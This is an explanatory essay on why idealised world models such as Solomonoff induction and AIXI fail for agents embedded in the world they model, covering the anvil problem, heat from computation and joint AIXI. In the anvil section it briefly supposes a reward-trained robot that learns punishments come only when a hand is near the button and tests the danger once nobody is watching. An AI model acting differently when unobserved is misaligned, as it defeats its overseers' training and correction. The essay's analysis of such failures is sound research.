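# Why idealised world models fail for agents inside the universe they model

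## World models with the agent outside, and what changes when it is inside

A world model is whatever an agent uses to represent its surroundings and predict what will happen. The agent may be a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. It takes in observations and picks actions, and everything it observes and acts on is its environment. An agent is embedded if it is a physical part of the world it reasons about, as every known agent is. Its memory takes up space in that world, its thinking uses time and energy, and other things in the world can predict, copy or damage it.

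The mathematical theories of how an agent ought to learn and choose mostly describe a dualistic agent, which stands apart from its environment and exchanges signals with it over fixed channels. Such an agent is also called Cartesian, after Descartes's split between mind and matter. Agent foundations, a small research field, studies among other things how much of this theory still holds when the agent is part of its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, surveys the obstacles, many of which concern world models. An agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so its model leaves things out and, taken literally, is false.

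### Learning by Bayes' rule

The standard account of learning starts from a list of hypotheses about the environment. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible run of observations. The agent's prior is the set of weights it gives the hypotheses before it has seen anything. After each observation it multiplies every weight by the probability which that hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. In symbols, for a hypothesis $h$ and evidence $e$:

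$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and the agent gives these hypotheses prior weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Three tosses land heads. The probability of this with a fair coin is 1/8, so that hypothesis's weight drops to 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.1125. A two-headed coin always lands heads, so its weight stays at 0.1. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are about 0.53 and 0.47. After ten heads in a row, the agent is 99% sure that the coin has two heads.

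Predictions are usually scored by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. A prediction of one half has a loss of one bit, and a correct prediction made with certainty has a loss of zero. Over the ten heads, the agent's total loss is 3.31 bits, while someone who knew from the start that the coin had two heads would have a loss of zero. The agent's total loss will never exceed $-\log_2 0.1$, or about 3.32 bits, however long the run of heads, because its overall forecast always gives the run at least a tenth of the probability that the two-headed forecast gives it.

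The same argument works for any list of hypotheses. The agent's overall forecast is a weighted sum of the forecasts on the list, so for any hypothesis $h$ with prior weight $w_h$, the agent gives any data at least $w_h$ times the probability that $h$ gives the same data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this property dominance. Taking logarithms shows that the agent's total loss exceeds that of $h$ by at most $-\log_2 w_h$. Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts and the prior as the agent's initial trust in each.

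That argument doesn't require any of the experts to be right. Suppose the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads. The first tails eliminates the two-headed hypothesis, so the agent becomes certain that the coin is fair and gives each side a probability of one half from then on. It loses one bit on every later toss, but its total loss stays within 0.16 bits of the fair-coin hypothesis's loss, so the guarantee still holds. Anyone who notices the pattern can bet against the agent at even odds and win every time.

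The missing assumption is realizability, which means that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses and has positive prior weight. This holds for a two-headed coin but not for one that alternates between heads and tails.

### Solomonoff induction

A natural remedy is to add more hypotheses to the list. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff took this about as far as it can go by including every computer program. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes the set-up as a turn-based game in which the environment sends the agent one bit per turn and the agent has to predict the next. Any program might be generating the bits. A program of length $\ell$ bits gets weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Since there are $2^N$ strings of $N$ bits, a prior with a finite total to spread over all strings has to give each long one less. The rule also matches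 Ockham's preference for simple explanations.

A program's weight can also be pictured as the chance of producing it with coin flips. If a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program, reads coin flips as its input, a given ten-bit program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of turning up. The program can use the remaining flips as a source of randomness, so the list covers random processes as well as deterministic ones. The agent learns by eliminating programs whose output conflicts with what it has seen, and it predicts from the weights of those that remain.

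Because the weight is $2^{-\ell}$, the general guarantee simplifies. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, shows that the extra log loss against any rival machine is less than the length of the program that makes the universal machine imitate the rival. If a rival forecasting method fits into a kilobyte, Solomonoff induction's total loss exceeds the rival's by at most about 8,000 bits, however long the run. Over eight million observations, that averages a thousandth of a bit each. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) adds that when a computable random process generates the data, the expected extra loss per symbol, compared with a predictor that already knows the process, tends to zero.

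The bound depends on the choice of universal machine because program lengths do. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that changing the machine changes the bound only by a constant, but that the constant can be large, which rules out any finite-time guarantee that holds for all machines. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, so although the method considers every program, it is not a program itself.

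### AIXI

Solomonoff's agent only watches. In 2000 Marcus Hutter gave it actions and a reward to pursue, and named the result AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its decision rule in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \,[r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

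Here $k$ is the present turn and $m$ is the last turn of the agent's life. On each turn the agent sends an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$ and a numerical reward $r$. $U$ is the universal machine and $q$ is a program for it.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would respond to the agent's actions with exactly this history of observations and rewards. This is Solomonoff's prior with the agent's actions as an extra input. The square bracket contains the total reward from now to the end. The alternating maxima and sums in front describe the planning. At each future turn, the agent takes its most promising action, then averages over what the environment might send back. A chess program searches in much the same way, but it uses the opponent's best reply where AIXI uses an average.

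Suppose AIXI is on its last turn, with two levers to choose from and two programs that fit its history. In the first program, which is ten bits long, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. In the second, which is twelve bits long, the left lever gives 0 and the right lever gives 3. The first program gets four times the weight of the second because it is two bits shorter. The left lever therefore scores 4 × 1 = 4 and the right lever scores 1 × 3 = 3, so AIXI pulls the left. If the right lever gave 5 in the second program, AIXI would pull the right lever, even though that program is less likely.

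*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, explains in what sense AIXI is optimal. AIXI collects the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the prior, but not the highest reward in every environment. It needs no separate rule for exploration, since an action that reduces uncertainty raises the reward the agent can expect later.

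Demski and Garrabrant are less impressed by that theorem, which they consider close to a restatement of the definition. They also mention a result that a variant which somewhat randomises its actions becomes optimal in the long run in any environment that behaves like a program with access to chance. Both results assume realizability. The prediction guarantee doesn't require that assumption, so AIXI predicts nearly as well as any computable rival in any world. Demski and Garrabrant say they do not know whether it also acts well in a world missing from its list.

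### Alexei and Emmy

To show what this leaves out, Demski and Garrabrant introduce two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might be. He may not know which game he is playing, but given the rules, he knows at once what any string of button presses will do. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can reach through the screen and change him.

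Emmy lives inside the world she acts on, with no controller and no function to optimise. Her choice of action is itself a fact about that world, and since she will take only one action, it is unclear what makes it better than the others. Her head is too small to hold even one accurate model of the world, let alone every possible model. She is made of the same material as everything around her, so she can improve herself but can also break.

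AIXI describes an agent like Alexei, the video-game player. Hutter, who invented AIXI, and Wyeth make the same comparison in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and call AIXI a Cartesian dualist. In 2012 Hutter had still described AIXI as "embedded" in its environment, in the looser sense of interacting with one. AIXI is outside the worlds it models partly because the environments on its list are computable and it is not, so, as Genewein and colleagues concede, it cannot consider itself part of any of them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans and colleagues, 2025) points out that a world containing a second AIXI is also missing from the first one's list, and proposes an extension of the theory to deal with this.

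The ideal rests on five assumptions:

| Assumption | How AIXI relies on it | What Emmy has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from the world | Actions go out and observations come in, and nothing else crosses | A body and a memory that the world can heat, copy or rewrite |
| Greater size than the world | The agent runs every candidate world in full | Less room than the one world she lives in |
| The truth among the hypotheses | The results about its actions need it | A set of simplifications, all of them false |
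| Knowledge of all logical consequences | The agent knows at once what each program will output | Conclusions that she has not yet worked out |
| A fixed vocabulary for goals | Reward arrives as a ready-made number | Goals about people or diamonds, which a better physics may describe in quite other terms |

These assumptions are related, but not perfectly. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) link realizability, the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, to the agent's size relative to its environment. Realizability works only when the agent is more expressive than its environment, and it fails once the environment contains other agents of similar or greater power. The problem is worse in games, because each player's hypotheses must allow for how the others actually behave, a condition called a grain of truth. Logical knowledge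 can fail separately. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a small agent that knows the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of its universe but can work out only a rough idea of what follows. AIXI doesn't have this problem because, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) observes, its ideal policy takes no account of the agent's own computation.

### What "a good model" could mean

False models are common. A street map omits the trees, but people can still use it to find the station. If usefulness were the only standard, an embedded agent would just need to choose the most useful simplification its resources allow.

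The difficulty is that another reasoner with more memory or more time may see exactly where the model goes wrong, as the bettor did with the alternating coin, and may profit from it. So what can "a good model" mean for an agent whose model must be false in ways a more capable agent could see?

Bayesian theory offers two accounts of what makes beliefs good. The first is that they converge on the truth, which requires the truth to be among the agent's hypotheses. The second is that they are safe from a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, a companion post to *Embedded Agency*, explains why the second account also fails. An agent cannot rule out every Dutch book unless it knows all the consequences of its beliefs, because someone who has worked out consequences it missed can construct one against it. The log-loss guarantee still holds,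 but only relative to the predictors on the agent's own list, which may not include the stronger reasoner's method.

### The objection that every theory idealises

A physicist could object that a theory of rational agents shouldn't have to fit inside a real agent. Mechanics uses frictionless planes and point masses, and nobody rejects it because real planes have friction.

The critics of AIXI accept much of this, and their favourite example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because its moves, unlike the steps in arithmetic, do not follow necessarily from one another. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching the complete tree of legal games. No computer could run it, and it took several new ideas before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. But Shannon's program cleared up Poe's confusion about what sort of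 work chess requires. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, want foundations of this kind for general intelligence.

Demski and Garrabrant answer the objection with a dispute between a programmer and a theorist. The programmer complains that nobody could ever run the theorist's model. The theorist replies that the model is meant to explain something that also matters for programs people do run, not to be run itself. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist. They say AIXI does help us understand one aspect of real agents, the part that resembles approximate Bayesian updating over a good enough set of hypotheses. But they argue that embedded agents must also solve several problems "different in kind" from that one.

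The wiki page *unbounded analysis* distinguishes two sorts of idealisation. One is unlimited computing power. The other is an unrealistic set-up in which the agent is bigger than its world and sealed off from it. Shannon's program needs only the first, and it still has to solve the actual problem of chess, which is choosing a move against an opponent who will reply. AIXI needs both, and the second removes what makes Emmy's position hard.

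The idealisation is useful where the agent is roughly separate from its environment. In Pacman, for example, the program receives the screen as input and outputs moves, but no move can act on the program itself. Hutter reports that an approximation of AIXI learned Pacman, tic-tac-toe and a simplified poker from scratch, without knowing the rules. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large language model to predict text approximates Solomonoff prediction and gets closer with scale, though they also see a significant gap between the theory and present practice.

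One can test which sort of idealisation is involved by asking whether more computing power would shrink the problem. *MIRI's Approach* describes choosing research problems in a similar way, by looking for questions that would stay unsolved even with plenty of computing power and very simple goals. In chess, more computing power does shrink the problem, since a bigger machine searches deeper and eventually plays perfectly. For an embedded agent, a bigger machine is also a bigger part of the world that the agent has to model. Soares illustrates this with a limited Solomonoff inductor, which considers only programs shorter than some fixed length that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. Running them all takes the inductor more than $t$ steps per turn, so simulating any world that contains the inductor also takes more than $t$. The inductor therefore leaves out every such world and gives its own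 existence a probability of zero. Raising $t$ does not help, because the inductor's running time rises with it.

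## Agents that leave themselves out of their world model

The programs AIXI uses to model the world can describe a robot in detail, including the computer in its chest. But they always take the agent's actions as outside input and don't treat that computer, or any other physical object, as the source of those actions. Nothing that happens in the world they describe can change how the agent picks its actions.

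The assumption that an agent is separate from the world it models suits someone playing a video game, but it is false of a robot, whose actions come from the computer in its chest. Critics of AIXI have looked for situations in which this error would change what the robot does.

### The anvil problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that a robot running a good approximation of AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) develops the argument as a dialogue between Bensinger and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI.

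The problem is that AIXI plans as if it will take the best available action on every future turn, even after an anvil has crushed it.

Suppose the robot has 100 turns left and earns a reward of 1 on each turn that it works. Dropping the anvil takes one turn. Under hypotheses with 95% of the weight, the drop only wastes that turn, and the robot works for the other 99. Under a hypothesis with the remaining 5%, the blow shakes something loose and doubles the reward from then on. The expected reward for dropping the anvil is 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 198, or about 104, compared with 100 for working, so the robot drops it and never earns anything again.

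A small shift in weight would prevent this. If 4% of the weight moved from the wasted-turn hypotheses to ones in which the reward is zero forever after the blow, the score for dropping the anvil would fall to 99.99 and the robot would keep working. Much of the debate is about whether AIXI could come to give such hypotheses enough weight.

Bensinger posted comments from three anonymous AIXI researchers. One sees no real difference between having no more observations and receiving a fixed observation, such as "black", with the worst possible reward. AIXI can predict the latter. Another points out that AIXI's list includes programs that halt, or loop forever without further output, and puts the prior probability of dying on turn $t$ at about $2^{-K(t)}$, where $K(t)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $t$. This researcher thinks that the right experiences could bring the probability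 close to 1, but offers no proof. In a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, Wyeth also mentions the looping programs and sees no reason they couldn't be the most plausible hypothesis in some cases.

So AIXI's list does contain something like death, but Bensinger answers that such hypotheses are too long. A program that reproduces everything the robot has seen and then stops needs a special rule for stopping, which isn't needed to explain the data. Some program that reproduces the same data and continues will always be shorter. Xia objects that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a Solomonoff inductor would readily predict 2 and then zeros forever. But a robot's experience up to the edge of a cliff doesn't look like a countdown, because every run of zeros has ended in a one and every punishment has stopped. Bensinger compares the robot to a person whose toaster has burned and cut them in bizarre ways all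 morning, and who would not conclude that the next slice of toast will end the universe.

This shows only that death won't be the robot's leading hypothesis. The robot may still avoid dropping the anvil, because a 4% probability of death was enough to stop it in the example, and the hypothesis that a blow to the head doubles the reward also needs a special rule.

Xia then suggests training the robot. Hutter has proposed that a human watch AIXI and press a button to reward or punish it, so the trainer could punish the robot a little whenever it lifts something heavy above its head. Bensinger objects that the robot would learn to avoid what its trainers consider dangerous, but would expect no punishment for a danger they had overlooked. It might also accept a small punishment for the chance of a large reward at the bottom of a cliff, so the threatened punishment would have to be about as large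 as all the reward it could ever hope to earn. And because it is very good at finding patterns, it would notice that punishments come only when a hand is near the button, and would test the cliff edge once nobody was there.

Changing the list of hypotheses is no easier. One could delete every hypothesis in which rewards continue after signs of imminent death, but nobody can write down all the camera images that a robot might see just before it dies. One could add a special DEATH symbol and delete every hypothesis in which anything else follows it. That rule is easy to write, but hypotheses that use the symbol are still longer than ones that don't. Xia proposes starting the robot in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body breaks. Bensinger replies that a good learner would recognise the trick, or else the false belief would distort the rest of its world model.

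One of the AIXI researchers thinks that all this asks too much, because any learner can make a fatal mistake before it has learned better, whether or not it understands its own workings. A commenter called Cyan added that small children would make this kind of mistake if their parents didn't watch them. Bensinger agreed that a learner also needs good data, and said that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a conception of death but eventually developed one.

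Bensinger thinks AIXI lacks a way that people have of predicting how something new will affect them. Someone who has never taken a hallucinogen can study what it does to mice and to other people, and expect a similar effect on themselves because they consider themselves the same sort of thing. AIXI can predict the effect on mice just as well, but none of its hypotheses describes AIXI as the same sort of thing as the mice.

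A commenter called itaibn0 described a case in which an AIXI agent might be able to foresee its own destruction. A single agent runs on several machines in different cities, which share all their data. When one machine breaks, the agent can no longer see or act in that city. After a few such losses, it has evidence that Bensinger's robot lacked at the cliff, a series of experiences from which it can extrapolate to having no machines left. Another commenter, lmm, asked why the agent would care, since it might regard the machines as allies rather than as itself. itaibn0 replied that if losing machines doesn't make the agent's goals harder to achieve, it has no reason to protect them. The example assumes that the cables between the machines stay intact. Cutting them would split the agent in two, and itaibn0 does not claim that AIXI would handle that sensibly.

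Perhaps the best reply treats damage as a change in what the actions do. If someone rewires the robot so that the command for its left arm moves the right one, AIXI sees the wrong arm move and learns that its commands now have different effects. One of the researchers points out that any computable scrambling of the actions gives another computable environment, which AIXI already considers. Wyeth has since proposed a variant of AIXI that works out what it would have done on each past turn and compares this with what its body did. If engineers tamper harmlessly with its processor before deploying it, the variant can learn which physical events scramble its actions and infer that an anvil would scramble them permanently.

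That would save the robot from the anvil, even though it would never regard the processor as what makes its choices. It wouldn't help the robot account for changes to how it chooses. Bensinger's robot assumes that its future actions will result from updating correctly on its present memories. Sensors on its memory chips would let it predict what the chips contain, but it wouldn't expect to make worse decisions after someone wiped them. AIXI would also see no benefit in a faster processor, because its model treats its choices as already ideal, though a physical approximation of AIXI could gain a great deal from one. Wyeth has not been able to prove that his variant would recognise this benefit.

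According to another comment by Wyeth, Hutter doesn't expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. An agent with a camera will see its own body act and form a model of its hardware, except perhaps of the part that produces and stores its actions, which is the part the anvil would crush.

### The Heating Up game

An agent's body can matter in less drastic ways. Soares describes a game in which an agent faces a box that holds ten prizes but is designed to give each agent only one. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but it requires a lot of computing, because the agent must reverse a hash, which means finding the input that a scrambling function turned into a given output. The box also has a thermometer, and it destroys all its prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. In that case the reward is 0 whichever action the agent takes. Otherwise, it is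 1 for P and 10 for X.

A sensible agent would estimate how hot the search would make it and settle for one prize if necessary. But the standard theory has no way of stating the problem. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to measure the intelligence of an agent $A$ by its total reward $R_M(A)$ in each computable environment $M$, with simpler environments weighing more:

$$LH(A) = \sum_{M} 2^{-\ell(M)}\, R_M(A)$$

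An environment here is a program that receives only the agent's actions. Two agents can both perform X correctly, one by recalling the answer and the other by searching for it. They send the same actions, so every $M$ gives them the same reward. But the box would give 10 to the agent that recalled the answer and 0 to the one that overheated while searching, so no $M$ in the sum can represent the box.

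When Soares announced the paper online, a commenter called benjyhirsch suggested a fix. Sensors could measure the computer's heat and add it to the agent's observations, so the agent could learn which of its actions lead to which readings. Soares agreed that an agent with a high Legg-Hutter score might then win the game, but he thought that AIXItl almost certainly would not. AIXItl is Hutter's computable version of AIXI, which considers only programs of up to $l$ bits and $t$ steps per turn. It needs roughly $t \cdot 2^l$ steps on every turn whichever action it chooses, so it could observe the heat but could not reduce it by computing less.

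The sensors would help if the agent's actions controlled the source of the heat. If the search ran on a separate processor with an on/off switch, overheating would be an ordinary consequence of turning the processor on, and AIXItl could learn to leave it off. To reduce the heat from its own deliberation, an agent needs a model in which it can choose how much to deliberate. The size of the reduction would also depend on the agent's hardware, which the Legg-Hutter measure leaves out.

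Another commenter, Pentashagon, proposed removing the action slot. The agent would have no outputs, and its computer would affect the world only through the side effects of running, such as heat. Soares replied that AIXI without actions is just Solomonoff induction, so it would update its hypotheses every turn, then do nothing, and would never learn to manage the side effects.

He saw a resemblance to *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), whose most extreme version treats the agent as a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter say this version seems to capture every problem of being embedded, but they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

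### Christiano's "existential despair"

A world model with an action slot can also fail by being too accurate. Christiano (2011), in *AIXI and Existential Despair*, imagines a computer that runs an approximation of AIXI inside an indestructible box. One wire brings observations in and another takes actions out. The universe obeys simple laws, and the agent can infer those laws and the starting conditions. Two models then predict its observations perfectly.

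In Model 1, the universe obeys physical law except at the output wire, where the model inserts the actions that the agent chooses. In Model 2, the universe obeys physical law everywhere. The computer in the box is part of that universe, so simulating the universe already puts the right values on the output wire, and the model ignores the action slot.

Suppose it takes $u$ bits to describe the universe, $i$ bits to locate the input wire, and $c$ bits to locate the output wire and specify how the agent's actions replace its values. Then

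$$\ell(\text{Model 1}) = u + i + c, \qquad \ell(\text{Model 2}) = u + i.$$

Christiano puts $c$ at about 10,000 bits and considers even that optimistic. Model 2 therefore outweighs Model 1 by a factor of $2^{10{,}000}$, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Observations can't change the ratio because both models make the same predictions.

According to Model 2, nothing the agent does makes any difference, which would be harmless on its own. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights of the two models, an action $a$ scores $w_1 V_1(a) + w_2 V_2$, where $V_1(a)$ is the reward that Model 1 predicts for it and $V_2$ is the reward that Model 2 predicts whatever the agent does. Since $w_2 V_2$ is the same for every action, the choice still depends only on Model 1, however small its weight. In a comment on the post, Wyeth writes that he expects the problem to cancel out in this way.

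But the argument rests mostly on the many other models the agent could consider. In Model 3, the agent's outputs have no effect unless it happens to send the string 0011011000111010100, which earns it a large reward. If that rule takes 100 bits, Model 3 is 9,900 bits shorter than Model 1 and has far more influence on what the agent does. The agent sends the string, nothing happens, and it moves on to a Model 4 with a different string. Christiano expects the agent's behaviour to be about this arbitrary, though he doesn't predict this exact sequence because the agent would have countless other odd models to consider.

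One commenter objected that for every model that rewards a string, an equally long one punishes it, so their effects should cancel. Christiano calls it "outlandishly unlikely" that all the strange models would cancel, and the figures above support him. Model 3 outweighs Model 1 by a factor with nearly 3,000 digits, so the rewards and punishments would have to balance to about that precision before Model 1 could guide the agent. Even then, the anvil problem would return as soon as someone opened the box. In Model 1 the output wire matches the agent's choices without any physical cause, so the agent has no reason to protect its computer.

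An agent too small to run Model 2 in full might avoid this problem. On almost every turn, it can check Model 1's prediction that the output wire carries the action the agent chose. To check Model 2, it would have to simulate its own computer, which it has time to do for only a few turns. If it treats every unchecked bit as a coin flip, Model 2 loses half its weight each time, and after 10,000 unchecked bits it no longer has a lead over Model 1.

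Christiano doubts that this would save it. A sane reasoner should give some fixed probability to physics being right even where it hasn't done the calculation. People do this when they accept that brains obey physical law. The agent might also be able to observe its own circuits, and once it can see the events that set the output wire's value, Model 1 has little left to explain. The agent's inference software may even rely on the fact that an algorithm produces its actions.

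Wyeth's main reply is that the argument is wrong about how AIXI works. When Hutter extended Solomonoff induction to agents, he made the actions a free input, so a hypothesis doesn't need extra bits to account for what they are. Another commenter gives the example of an agent that sends its output to a repeater, which returns it unchanged. The hypothesis "it's a repeater" is much shorter than any account of the same string that ignores the agent's output.

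That reply works for an agent that models only its surroundings. For such an agent, a hypothesis that ignores the action slot must also describe the agent's computer, so a hypothesis that reads the actions from the slot is shorter. In Christiano's example, however, the shortest hypothesis describes the whole universe, which already includes the computer. The 10,000 bits specify where in that universe the actions go, and supplying the actions as input doesn't reduce that number. AIXI itself has a better defence, because no computable universe can contain it, but that defence doesn't apply to a physical approximation of AIXI.

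Wyeth accepts that the argument is relevant to a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. He and Hutter have since analysed that version.

### Joint AIXI

Researchers had mostly assumed, without proof, that such an agent would fail. Wyeth and Hutter define it precisely and call it joint AIXI. They write the agent's history as a single string of alternating actions and percepts, $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \ldots$, where a percept is an observation together with a reward. Joint AIXI predicts the whole string with Solomonoff's universal distribution, $\xi_U$, so its hypotheses have to account for the actions too. The probability of the next percept follows from the usual rule for conditional probabilities:

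$$\xi^U(e_t \mid a_1 e_1 \ldots a_{t-1} e_{t-1} a_t) = \frac{\xi_U(a_1 e_1 \ldots a_t e_t)}{\xi_U(a_1 e_1 \ldots a_{t-1} e_{t-1} a_t)}$$

The agent then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward according to these probabilities.

In joint AIXI, a physical description of the agent's processor can gain weight by predicting what the agent does, whereas ordinary AIXI counts only predictions of percepts. Joint AIXI also reweights its hypotheses according to the action it is considering, so it follows a kind of evidential decision theory, in which an action counts partly as evidence about the world. The action slot has not disappeared completely, because joint AIXI still plans by using its distribution to predict percepts for the actions it might take and searching through those actions much as AIXI does.

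Joint AIXI's learning is less secure because its actions are harder to compute than any hypothesis on its list. The process that generates the string it is trying to predict is therefore not among its hypotheses, so realizability fails. Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to prove anything useful about the actions, so they consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

Wyeth and Hutter test the agent on about the simplest environment possible, in which it sends a bit and receives the same bit back as its reward. A history might begin 00 11 11 00 11, and a person would soon notice that the second bit of each pair copies the first. But *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proves that for some infinite strings of this form, Solomonoff's distribution gives infinitely many of the copied bits a probability below some fixed number less than 1. Wyeth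 and Hutter conclude that for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the whole run of rewards shrinks to zero.

That can't happen to AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses include the copying environment, so by dominance its total log loss on the rewards stays bounded whatever the actions are, whereas joint AIXI's loss grows without bound for some actions.

The failure has to do with missing probability. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities that $\xi_U$ gives to 0 and 1 as the next bit can add up to less than 1. The rest belongs to the possibility that no bit comes. Normalising the distribution removes this possibility by dividing each probability by their sum:

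$$\hat{\xi}_U(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\xi_U(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\xi_U(0 \mid x_{<t}) + \xi_U(1 \mid x_{<t})}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for all the bits before turn $t$. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that the normalised distribution does learn patterns like this one. If a program can tell which bits follow a rule and compute them from earlier bits, the predictions for those bits approach certainty, even if an adversary picks all the others. Wyeth and Hutter show that, as a result, the normalised version of joint AIXI's distribution learns to predict every deterministic environment on AIXI's list, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as the percepts never stop.

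Together, the two theorems show that the original version repeatedly gives too much probability to there being no next bit. It must already give almost no probability to the wrong bit, since normalising is enough to fix its predictions. If programs that stop are AIXI's version of death, joint AIXI repeatedly overestimates the chance that it is about to die.

The positive result is limited to deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely that it extends to environments that involve chance, though they leave the question open, and the theorem doesn't establish how quickly the learning happens. They also mention that one can combine the hypotheses differently, by turning each joint hypothesis into a rule that predicts percepts from actions before taking the weighted average. Hypotheses then no longer gain weight by predicting the actions well. The resulting distribution predicts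 percepts at least as well as either AIXI's or joint AIXI's, up to a constant factor in the probabilities.

Wyeth and Hutter showed that joint AIXI's predictions can fail, but the failure requires an adversary to pick the actions. A real joint AIXI would pick its own and might never produce a sequence that causes the failure. Nobody knows whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments when following its own policy. Reflective versions of AIXI and Self-AIXI avoid the difficulty by including the agent's own behaviour among the hypotheses.

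### Separate models of the environment, the agent and both together

Joint AIXI uses one distribution both to predict what it will do and to work out what would happen if it did something else. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) separate these tasks. Their environment model predicts observations from any sequence of actions, and their agent model predicts actions from any sequence of observations. Their joint model takes no input and predicts the actions and observations that the agent and environment produce together.

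They define the smallest adequate model of each kind, which they call canonical, by grouping histories that lead to the same predictions. In the joint model, two histories $h$ and $h'$ count as the same state if

$$\Pr(\text{future actions and observations} \mid h) = \Pr(\text{future actions and observations} \mid h').$$

The other two models use the same idea with different predictions, and their sizes can differ enormously. For example, an environment might contain one hidden bit. Action 0 replaces the bit with a fresh coin flip, and action 1 leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent sees a reading of the bit that is wrong one time in ten. One reading of 1 after a reset makes the odds 9 to 1 that the hidden bit is 1. A second reading of 1 without another reset makes them 81 to 1, and a third makes them 729 to 1. The environment model has to allow for any number of readings without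 a reset, so it needs infinitely many states.

If this environment is connected to a simple controller that never leaves the bit alone more than twice before resetting it, the odds can never go beyond 729 to 1, and the joint model needs only five states. So an agent much smaller than its world might still have room for an exact model of how the two will interact.

However, the joint model covers only what the controller actually does. Baltieri and colleagues also define an environment model restricted to those actions. For any other action, it returns a failure symbol and continues to return it forever. In the example, this model has six states, one of them for failure. They prove that the joint model always determines the restricted model, which has at most one more state than the joint model. But if a robot's controller never drops an anvil on the robot's head, the restricted model returns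 only the failure symbol for that action, so the robot can't use it to decide whether dropping the anvil would be a bad idea.

The joint model puts the agent's behaviour inside the world model, but it still takes the interface between agent and environment as given. The paper's first definition makes the interface two finite sets, possible actions and possible observations, each with at least two members. Nothing in the model can change these sets or end the exchange. Heat from the agent's processor appears only if someone has included it among the observations. An anvil can affect which symbols come next but can't stop them coming, and the failure symbol represents an action that the agent never takes, not the agent's death. The model would need a bridge rule to specify where in the physical world the symbols occur, and that location may change. Soares points out that successful learning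 is much harder to define when the boundary between agent and environment can move.

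## What a part of the world can know about the whole

Soares's limited Solomonoff inductor assigns zero probability to its own existence because it takes longer to run than any hypothesis it considers. For example, if it runs every program of up to 20 bits for 1,000 steps per turn, it has about two million programs to run. Each turn then takes about two billion steps, two million times the limit for each hypothesis.

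Soares concludes that an embedded agent has to reason about environments it cannot compute. Demski and Garrabrant summarise the difficulty as "An agent can't fit inside its own head." A fully detailed model of the world would include a fully detailed model of the agent, which would have to be as big as the agent itself.

The slogan fails to distinguish three abilities: storing an exact description of the world, working out from that description what will happen before it happens, and announcing a prediction that the world can react to. Being part of the world affects each ability differently.

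### Programs that contain their own description

The limited inductor is missing from its own list because it runs for too many steps. Its program can be short, since it only has to run every program up to a given length for a given number of steps, and even a limit of a trillion steps takes just 40 bits to write down. If the length limit were 10,000 bits, the inductor's own program would probably fit, and so might a program for a simple world that contains it. The time limit would still exclude both.

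A program can even contain its own complete text. The obvious way of writing one fails, because a program that prints a text has to quote it, and then it has to quote the quotation as well, and so on. The trick is to use the same words twice, once as an instruction and once as the material it works on:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

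Anyone who follows this instruction produces the whole line, quotation marks included. Programmers call a program of this kind a quine.

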